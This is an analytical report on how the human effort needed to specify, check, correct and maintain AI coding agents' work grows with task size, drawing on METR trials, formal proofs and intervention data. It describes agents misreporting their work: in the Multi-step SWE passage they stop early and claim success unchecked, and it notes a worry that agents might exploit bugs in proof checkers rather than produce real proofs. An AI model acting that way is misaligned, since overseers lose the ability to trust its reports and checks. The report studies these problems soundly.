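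METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for this variation. Some had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem at all. These faults are more serious because the tests should have caught them. If maintainers have to read every passing change to find the ones they would reject, the tests only save them from reading the changes that failed.

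The study probably overstates the problem for current agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and agents had one attempt without feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The human-written solutions to the benchmark's issues changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study can't show whether the gap between passing automatic checks and being acceptable widens as changes grow.

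Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. An agent would then use its retries to match details nobody wanted. In a small check by METR, maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues.

A lot of work has no usable test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work in November 2026. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of capability, so strong results on tasks with automatic scoring don't yet mean that people can stop checking other kinds of work.

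### Formal proof

Unlike tests, which check examples, a proof can cover every possible input. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, normally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For software, such a proof can show that a program always meets its specification.

Before AI, this certainty took a lot of human work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in 2009. Designing and writing its 8,700 lines of C took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that the code met its specification took about 20 person-years, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. The team expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about 6 person-years.

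Proof effort also seems to have grown faster than the size of the statements being proved. In 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues analysed 15,018 intermediate results from seL4 and two other large verification projects. The length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement, and their group had earlier found that effort was proportional to proof length. Together, these findings suggest that a statement twice as large would take about four times the effort to prove. This doesn't necessarily hold for larger programs, which may need more statements instead of larger ones.

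If AI writes the proof, this term disappears from human effort. The clearest demonstration so far is an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 85,000 hours to read it, or more than 40 years of full-time work.

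A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They had established four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The 17 million lines compile without errors.
- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly that statement.
- Every step is logically valid.

Computers did almost all the work for the last three. The first requires people who understand the mathematics, but the statement takes only a line or two. The statement is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the known zeros at negative even numbers, has real part one half. It depends on definitions, such as that of the zeta function, which come from a shared library called Mathlib. Experts had vetted the statement before the proof existed.

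Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the file containing only the statements of Alpöge's five main theorems and their background has 51,692 declarations, such as definitions and supporting results, while the full proof has 1,468,418. One program checked the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three, both on computers running dozens of processes in parallel.

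People also have to trust the checking program. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs in 2026, including in Lean's own. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He therefore wrote a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did several independently written checkers. Building these tools took considerable work, but the same checker handles a proof of 100 lines or 17 million, so the work doesn't grow with the length of the proof or have to be repeated for each one.

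A valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines what Lean code can establish about the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 of the results have Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed it did.

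This is a bigger problem for software, because its specifications are longer. The top-level specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the program. An operating system's specification also grows with the number of things the system has to do, whereas the statement of the Riemann hypothesis stays the same length however long the proof becomes. With formal proof, the human effort in verification should therefore grow about as fast as the specification, which people still have to read and understand. If the specification's length is proportional to the program's, the exponent is still 1, though with a lower coefficient.

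A proof also depends on its assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler worked correctly. If an early version of Carlini's compiler had been used to compile the kernel, the kernel could have misbehaved even though its proof was valid.

### Agents that review other agents' code

Where tests and proofs don't cover what people care about, another agent can read the code instead. In a vendor-sponsored survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, 47% of respondents said that agents review code that those same agents wrote. The sponsorship is a reason not to rely on the exact figure. The result shows that the practice is common among the respondents, but not how many faults these reviews find.

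Agents clearly find some problems. The automatic reviewer in Abdo and Brom's planning process reported a serious problem in most first drafts. Carlini had one agent remove duplicate code and another criticize the compiler's design, but he still rated the quality of the code well below what an expert would produce. Greenblatt's experience suggests a reason, since agents in his research projects often considered work good when it wasn't. An agent that makes this mistake as an author will probably make it as a reviewer too.

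Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer finds half of the defects it can recognize. In the first case below, the reviewers can recognize every defect and miss different ones by chance. In the second, 30% of the defects come from a misunderstanding that all the reviewers share.

| Number of AI reviewers | Defects left if all are recognizable | Defects left if 30% are not |
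|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 48% |
| 5 | 3% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% |

Shared misunderstandings are most likely when the same model writes and reviews the code, especially if it works from the same ambiguous request both times. A model from another company may help, but it has probably learned from much of the same public code. Regehr used a different company's agent to repair the compiler, but he used random programs and established compilers to check the repairs rather than relying on the agent's opinion.

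People can measure how much an AI reviewer misses by checking some of the changes it has approved. If a careful reader finds no defects in a random sample of 300, the earlier sampling rule shows that fewer than 1% of the reviewer's approvals contain a defect that such a reader would notice. At 72 lines per change and 200 lines an hour, reading the sample takes about 108 hours. That averages about four seconds per change for a company that merges 100,000 similar changes a year, but a team that merges only 300 a year would have to read all of them. Both would need to repeat the check when they switch to a new model or give agents a different kind of work.

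## Intervening in long tasks and repairing the result

When tests or reviewers find a fault that an agent can't fix, a person has to correct it. That person may redirect the agent while it works, repair the finished code, or deal with the fault months later in software that customers already use. The human effort these corrections add to a large task depends on how often agents make errors they can't fix and how long each repair takes. Researchers have measured the frequency of such errors far more often than the repair time.

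### How failures accumulate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. Each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need, carries the same chance of a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. The chance of failing in the next moment, after surviving so far, is the hazard rate, and in this model it stays constant. If h is the time horizon at 50% success, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

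P = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should therefore succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This would happen if failing any one step meant failing the task, as in Liang's account of compounding errors. Under this model, the horizon at 99% success is about a seventieth of the horizon at 50%, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

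Recovery from mistakes can change the curve in two ways. If an agent catches half of its otherwise fatal mistakes throughout the task, the hazard halves and the horizon doubles, but the curve keeps its shape. If the agent gets better at avoiding or fixing mistakes as it works, for instance because it has learned the codebase, the hazard falls during the task and the success rate drops more slowly as tasks get longer. Ord saw a possible sign of this in METR's human testers. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies about 0.4% at 12 hours under a constant hazard, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord also noted that mixing testers of different ability could produce the same pattern.

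Agents fitted the constant hazard better, which suggested that they recovered poorly from earlier mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 model with those of a newer model and found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same data:

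P = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

This is the original model when k is 1, but when k is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for an agent or person with a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 92% | 82% | 73% |
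| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation that fits about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks, close to the column for k = 0.6. But in this account, agents fail at long tasks because the tasks are harder, not because mistakes accumulate, so there may be no single mistake a person could fix to save the attempt.

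### From failure rates to repairs

The value of k would matter a great deal for human effort if it described what happens within a task. Suppose a person repairs each failure on the spot and the agent continues from there. The expected number of repairs is then

repairs = 0.69 × (t/h)^k

so k is the scaling exponent for the number of interventions.

| Task length | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
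| 1 × horizon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 × horizon | 2.8 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 100 × horizon | 11 | 69 | 693 |

At k = 0.6, a task ten times as long needs four times as many repairs. This assumes that the agent keeps whatever made it more reliable after each repair. If every repair instead resets its hazard to the starting level, the number of repairs on very long tasks is again proportional to their length.

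However, a success curve can't show whether the hazard falls within a task. For example, half of all tasks might be easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. If the hazard were constant in each group, the agent would succeed at 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard for all tasks, 45% success at one hour would mean about 4% at four hours. The overall curve makes the agent look more reliable as a task goes on, but only because nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

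Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. The curves that Hamilton and METR fitted are compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely anyone measures them. Zhao then uses repeated attempts at the same task to test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a similar two-hour task once. If agents succeed more often at the pair of one-hour attempts, doubling the length of a task more than doubles the risk, and k is above 1.

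Zhao's main analyses gave no clear evidence that the hazard falls. For all five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates pointed to a k above 1, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches. The newer data gave the same result for three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used all pairs of attempts and only tasks that people had completed while being timed, the estimates no longer pointed to a k above 1 for any of the ten leading models. This is a serious limitation for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the newer set that were eight hours or longer.

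A k above 1 could mean that mistakes compound, or that a task which takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. To tell which, researchers would have to give agents shorter and longer versions of the same task. For now, Hamilton's 0.6 is weak evidence that interventions increase more slowly than task size, and Zhao's estimates are weak evidence that they increase faster.

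### Success on longer tasks

Repeated attempts also show when a person has to step in. When METR ran GPT-5 several times on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again takes almost no human time, but it helps only with the tasks that had mixed results. Someone has to help with the tasks the agent always fails, or do them by hand.

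Newer benchmarks extend this to much larger jobs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 dependent steps. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from the code the agent left in the previous step, so a poor early design stays in place. An attempt succeeds only if every step passes.

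The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. With four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once. If it had had the same 18.5% chance on every task, it would have solved about 56% in four attempts, so the failures were again concentrated in particular tasks. Agents often passed individual steps, but those that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. A person therefore can't rely on the agent to ask for help.

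The agents may need only a little help despite these low scores. The chains have 8.3 steps on average. If every step were equally difficult and independent, an 82% chance of passing each would produce the overall rate of 18.5%, and the agent would fail about 1.5 steps per chain. A person who repaired those steps could rescue the whole chain, but the benchmark doesn't measure how long the repairs would take.

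*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 long tasks, on which they processed an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) used 239 smaller tasks from real sessions, each attempted 36 times. The 61 tasks that no attempt solved had a median of 11 files in the reference solution, compared with 7 for the others. Their descriptions were also longer, at about 3,100 characters compared with 2,500. Even among tasks from the same project, success rates were lower when the solution had more files or the description was longer.

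Agents fail more often on larger tasks, but a success rate doesn't measure repair time. Suppose two agents each fail five out of ten eight-hour tasks. Each time, the first leaves a wrong setting that takes ten minutes to find, and the second leaves a design that takes six hours to replace. Their scores are identical, but the first needs 50 minutes of repair and the second 30 hours. Work may also remain after an agent passes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that leading models since the arrival of coding agents had horizons a median of 3.6 times longer than the earlier trend predicted, but cautions that completing a month-long benchmark task doesn't show that anyone could deploy and maintain the result.

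### Interventions in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each session succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

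OpenAI shows the other task sizes only in a chart, without stating the figures. It says agents need considerable steering, especially as tasks become more complex. That fits with interventions becoming more common on larger tasks, but the exponent depends on the average number of interventions per task, and "1 or more" covers a task with one intervention as well as a task with twenty. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out cases where people intervened repeatedly and still failed.

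The number of interventions also doesn't show how much time they take. On a six-hour task, a 30-second reminder to continue gives an effort ratio of about 0.1%, while an hour of debugging gives 17%. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. As a rough limit, researchers who did nothing but supervise could have spent at most about 2.6 hours on each agent-day. This limit is relative to agents' running time, though, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people would.

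Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among the company's own employees, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of turns for people with about ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

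Many interruptions aren't corrections. Anthropic grouped 500,000 of them by cause:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| Supplying missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The first group includes both late specification and repair, so counts of interruptions don't separate the two. The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Answering those questions takes human time that a count of interruptions doesn't include.

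In data from Anthropic's wider customer base, by contrast, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. A smaller share of actions doesn't necessarily mean less work. If a complex task had ten times as many actions, 7.7 times as many would involve people, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.89. Both percentages are upper limits because Anthropic's classifier sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

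### Why fewer interventions may not save as much time

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's research on time horizons, has warned against assuming that halving the number of interventions halves the labour. A better agent probably fails in more complicated ways, and each remaining failure takes a person longer to deal with. Suppose an agent needs ten interventions on a task, five that take two minutes and five that take ten, for a total of an hour. If the next version avoids the five two-minute ones, the number of interventions falls by half but the time falls only to 50 minutes.

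Likewise, if the average intervention by Anthropic's employees became 64% longer as the number fell from 5.4 to 3.3, they saved no time. Interventions may also have become shorter, because a newer agent might explain its work better or find the cause of a fault after a single hint. We can't tell which happened without data on how long the interventions took.

When a session runs into trouble, the outcome also depends more on who is supervising. In the study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions described earlier, Anthropic separately analyzed those that had hit problems such as errors or failed tests. Experts in the subject got 15% of these sessions to succeed, with hard evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% without writing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Abandoned sessions take little correction time, so data on human effort can make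 an unfinished task look easy.

Kwa argues that turning a time horizon into hours saved would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand on tasks of different lengths. Researchers could get this data from screen recordings or detailed code-editor logs, which would also let them check whether the average intervention takes longer on larger tasks. If it does, correction time could scale with a larger exponent than the number of corrections.

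### Repairing code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update*, a small study from August 2025, did estimate repair time. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent model from early that year, on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent worked alone and didn't see the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. On average, 38% of its attempts passed those tests (±19 percentage points).

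METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. All 15 had at least three kinds of problem. Even the four that passed the maintainers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of these four had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems.

| Agent's pull requests | Number | Estimated repair time | Share of the maintainers' average time |
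|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 4 | 26 minutes | 33% |
| Failed the tests | 11 | about 48 minutes | 61% |
| All | 15 | 42 minutes | 54% |

The middle row follows from the other two. It suggests that failing the tests less than doubled the repair time, so a pass or fail result, which is all that most benchmarks record, captured only part of the labour. Repairing code that passed still took a third of the original time, not counting the time to write instructions or first read the code.

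METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human solution, and nobody carried out the repairs. The developers who wrote those solutions might have been faster at repairing the code. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and the agent had only basic tools and a single attempt. METR thought better instructions might have fixed some of the faults. The estimates don't show how repair time varies between 20-minute and four-hour issues, so we can't use them to calculate an exponent for how repair time scales with task size.

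Later work suggests that agents improved but the gap remained. In METR's 2026 study of test-passing changes, described in the previous section, maintainers would still have rejected about half. That study used newer models and actual maintainers, but it recorded their decisions, not how long repairs would take. A rejected change might need one renamed function or a complete rewrite. Current agents can also act on a reviewer's comments, so for many faults the human work is now describing the problem and checking the new version.

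### Maintenance after merging

Correction continues after code is merged, as users find bugs, the libraries a program depends on change, and developers clean up old design mistakes. James Shore, a software consultant, models this work in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*. In his model, each month of writing code leads to ten days of maintenance in the first year and five days in every later year, not counting new features. These are illustrative numbers that he thinks a crowd of developers might give.

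In Shore's model, a team that starts from nothing spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. If code takes half as much time to maintain, the team reaches that point after 68 months, and if it takes twice as much, after only 10. Shore then supposes that the team starts using an agent after three years and writes code twice as fast.

| Cost of maintaining the same amount of output | What happens in Shore's model |
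|---|---|
| Twice as high as before | The gain in time for new work is gone after 5 months |
| Unchanged | The gain is gone after 19 months |
| Half as high | The team stays ahead of where it would have been without the agent |

Maintenance work depends on how much code exists, not on how quickly someone wrote it. If each month's worth of code takes five days a year to maintain, a developer with about 250 working days a year has no time for anything else once they are responsible for 50 months' worth. Writing code faster means reaching that limit sooner. If the team stops using the agent, it loses the speed but still has to maintain the extra code.

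Maintenance on this scale would outweigh the effort saved by better supervision. Suppose an agent produces a month of work, or 167 hours, from two hours of human attention, an effort ratio of 1.2%. If people then spend ten eight-hour days maintaining the code in the first year, the ratio rises to 49%, and each later year adds 24 percentage points. Because maintenance time is proportional to the amount of code, it also keeps the exponent at 1, even if specification and review grow more slowly.

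The calculation depends on people doing the maintenance. *Just aim the cannon correctly* accepts Shore's individual claims but not his conclusion. Shore himself mentions one way around it, which is to use AI to speed up maintenance even if the code is no easier to maintain. If agents halved the human time for each bug fix and upgrade, a developer could look after 100 months' worth of code instead of 50. Shore's graphs also show the share of time left for new work, not the total built so far. A team whose share has dropped back to its old level still has the extra features it built in the meantime.

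Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have been making fewer mistakes or fixing more of them along the way. But if total sessions grew by more than about 74% over the same period, the number spent on fixing code still rose. The data also doesn't show how much time this work takes.

Studies that follow code over time disagree about whether AI makes it harder to maintain. A 2025 study by Hao He and colleagues compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor with an agent, with similar projects that had not. Output rose sharply at first, but most of the gain disappeared within about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and these increases lasted. More code produces more warnings,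 and a warning isn't necessarily a bug, but the researchers also found that the added complexity and warnings slowed later development, as Shore predicts.

An experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, also from 2025, found no such drawback. Its 151 participants were mostly professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI assistance and others without it. New participants then extended the resulting programs without AI. They took about as long, and their code was of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developer had used AI. The comparison of merged pull requests by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, described earlier, also found that agents' changes were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs.

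These results may be compatible. In Borg's experiment, each person built one feature, understood it and handed it on. In the Cursor projects, changes accumulated for months, often faster than before. Even if AI-written code is as good as human code line by line, a project could become harder to maintain because it grows faster than its developers' knowledge of it. None of this evidence covers the agents of late 2026, which write better code but also much more of it.

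If developers understand their code less, each bug could take more work to fix, even if the number of bugs stayed the same. Spiros Xanthos, whose company sells AI tools for running software, says in McKinsey's *Resolve AI CEO Spiros Xanthos* that developers now often know less about the systems they release. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but it is plausible that knowing less makes repairs slower. A developer who wrote a payment system last month may know at once where a rounding error comes from, while one who only approved it may have to read 1,000 lines first, which takes five hours at 200 lines an hour.

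An agent can do that reading instead, and a person may not need to understand the code if there is a reliable way to check the repair. Regehr never tried to understand the 11 fixes that Codex made to Carlini's compiler, because testing the compiler on hundreds of thousands of random programs could show whether they worked. A team with an unfamiliar payment system and few tests has no such check, so someone has to work out what the code should have done before the team can accept the agent's repair.

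## Timing developers with and without AI

Timing people on comparable tasks, some with AI and some without, directly measures the total time that specification, review and repair take. Measuring each one separately leaves that total unknown.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and features from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 110 tasks without AI and 136 with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

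Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Since the developers were wrong even about whether AI saved them time, self-reported savings need some independent check.

These results describe tools that are now far out of date, in a setting that was hard for them. The projects were ten years old on average, with more than a million lines of code and strict standards. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the slowdown seemed larger on kinds of task they already knew well. Tasks took 1.19 times as much human time with AI as without it. This is an upper limit on the effort ratio because the time with AI includes time people spent writing code by hand.

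### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings, they analysed 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information than when it wasn't. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent a larger share writing prompts and, to a lesser extent, sitting idle. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective* adds that they spent less time testing and more time operating the code editor.

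On a two-hour task, those shares would mean about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes of waiting. But the labelled recordings average only 68 minutes, because the staff started with the shortest ones. Many developers also didn't record small changes they made after a colleague's review. In 16% of the recordings with AI allowed, the developer didn't use it, so the shares for tasks where people used AI must be somewhat higher.

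The 9% also looks low given that three quarters of developers reported reading every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often made major changes to its code. When a developer rejected a suggestion and wrote the code by hand, that time was labeled as coding, although the failed attempt was part of the overhead of using AI.

Time also doesn't measure how demanding the work is. Some developers found the work less tiring with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a newer survey in which 72% said that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. An hour of supervision may therefore be harder work than an hour of programming.

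### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported results based on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
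| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results suggest a saving, but both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. If AI cut the time of half the developers by 10% and of the other half by 60%, the average saving would be 35%, but the trial would show only 10% if everyone in the second half stayed away.

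Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another never completed any task that the coin flip had assigned to the group without AI.

The missing tasks would also distort an estimate of the scaling exponent. If developers withhold 20-hour tasks that need only two hours with AI, the remaining large tasks are those where AI helps less, so human time appears to grow faster with task size than it really does. In records of everyday use, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because developers may do large, unfamiliar tasks without AI.

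Running several agents at once also made task times harder to measure. Suppose a developer alternates between two tasks, each of which needs 30 minutes of attention and 30 minutes of agent work, and finishes both after an hour. Each task took an hour from start to finish but only 30 minutes of the developer's attention. If each would take an hour by hand, AI saved no time by the first measure and half the time by the second. METR had asked for active time, but some developers said this was hard to report when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

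Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. A speedup should compare the time taken to produce the same result.

### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to examine how the time saved with AI varied across tasks and developers. Across the second trial, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% when the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% otherwise. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the most favourable cases in it, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour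 a large saving and doesn't offer the result as a best guess.

The split at an expected saving of one hour comes closest in either trial to a result by task length, since AI can save an hour only on a task that would take longer than that. If tasks above the cutoff were four times as long as the others on average, savings of 12% on them and 5% on the others would give an apparent exponent of 0.94 for total human time. This is very weak evidence that AI helps more on longer tasks, because TFD picked the cutoff partly for producing a larger difference, and because developers expect large savings on tasks that suit AI as well as on long ones. In the first trial, developers weren't slowed down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of a third or more.

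### Counting minutes in transcripts

Researchers can use transcripts of agent sessions to estimate time savings without asking anyone to work without AI. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. Failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

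METR estimated human time by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several sessions, which avoids the double counting in the second trial. METR then divided the estimated time without AI by this active time and got savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, a range that includes the statistical uncertainty for each person.

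| Staff member | Average number of main agents at once | Active hours per day | Savings factor | Human time as a share of time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 9% |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 16% |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 20% |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 26% |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 30% |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 32% |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 47% |

Person A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, then let agents run for one to three hours while starting other agents. Taken literally, A's figures amount to about 130 hours of an engineer's work per active day. METR doesn't believe A created that much value and calls the factors soft upper bounds on the real gain.

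One reason is that people do extra work when AI makes it take less time. METR asked one staff member about eight pull requests, and work that they wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR (2026) illustrates the effect with a document that takes an hour with or without AI and a pull request that takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Someone who used to produce one of each in six hours might now produce one document and five pull requests in the same time. The new output would have taken 26 hours without AI, which implies a speedup of 4.3 times. But the old output now takes two hours, a speedup of only 3 times. The gain in value is somewhere between 3 and 4.3 times. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) also concludes that measures of speed probably overstate value.

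The factors also cover only work done with Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster in meetings for the other half gets 2.5 times as much done overall. The estimates of time without AI are probably too high. When METR compared 34 of them with human estimates, the AI judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, but mostly longer. Staff members' estimates of their own savings were all lower than the figures from the transcripts.

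The method can count too little or too much human time. If someone types an instruction at 10:00, reads the resulting code until 10:50 and then types an approval, the method records 20 minutes instead of 50, because only two ten-minute windows contain a message. It also leaves out reading on paper, thinking during a walk and reviews by colleagues. But it counts a ten-second message as ten minutes. For someone who reviews code carefully, the missing reading time probably outweighs this overcounting and makes the savings factor too high.

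The most extreme of A's transcripts shows several of these problems. A sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated 785 minutes of work, and the savings factor was 196, so the method counted about four minutes of human time. That can't include writing the specification or carefully reading 23 evaluations. The work also comes to about 34 minutes per tool, which makes it more like 23 half-hour tasks than one 13-hour project.

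### What the timings reveal about task size

None of these studies varied task size deliberately. In the first trial, METR asked developers to split anything longer than two hours where possible, and the tasks averaged two hours. The exponent that such short tasks suggest can be misleading, as the example of the three teams showed. Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect of AI with a formula that assumes it is the same percentage at every length:

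log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's estimate of the time without AI. Adding a term γ × AI × log(forecast) would test the assumption. Time would then be proportional to the forecast raised to the power δ without AI and δ + γ with AI, so a negative γ would mean that AI helps more on longer tasks. Anyone can fit this model to the public data, but the spread of the forecasts and the width of the published interval imply a margin of roughly ±0.25 for γ in the first trial, too wide to distinguish an exponent of 0.85 from 1.

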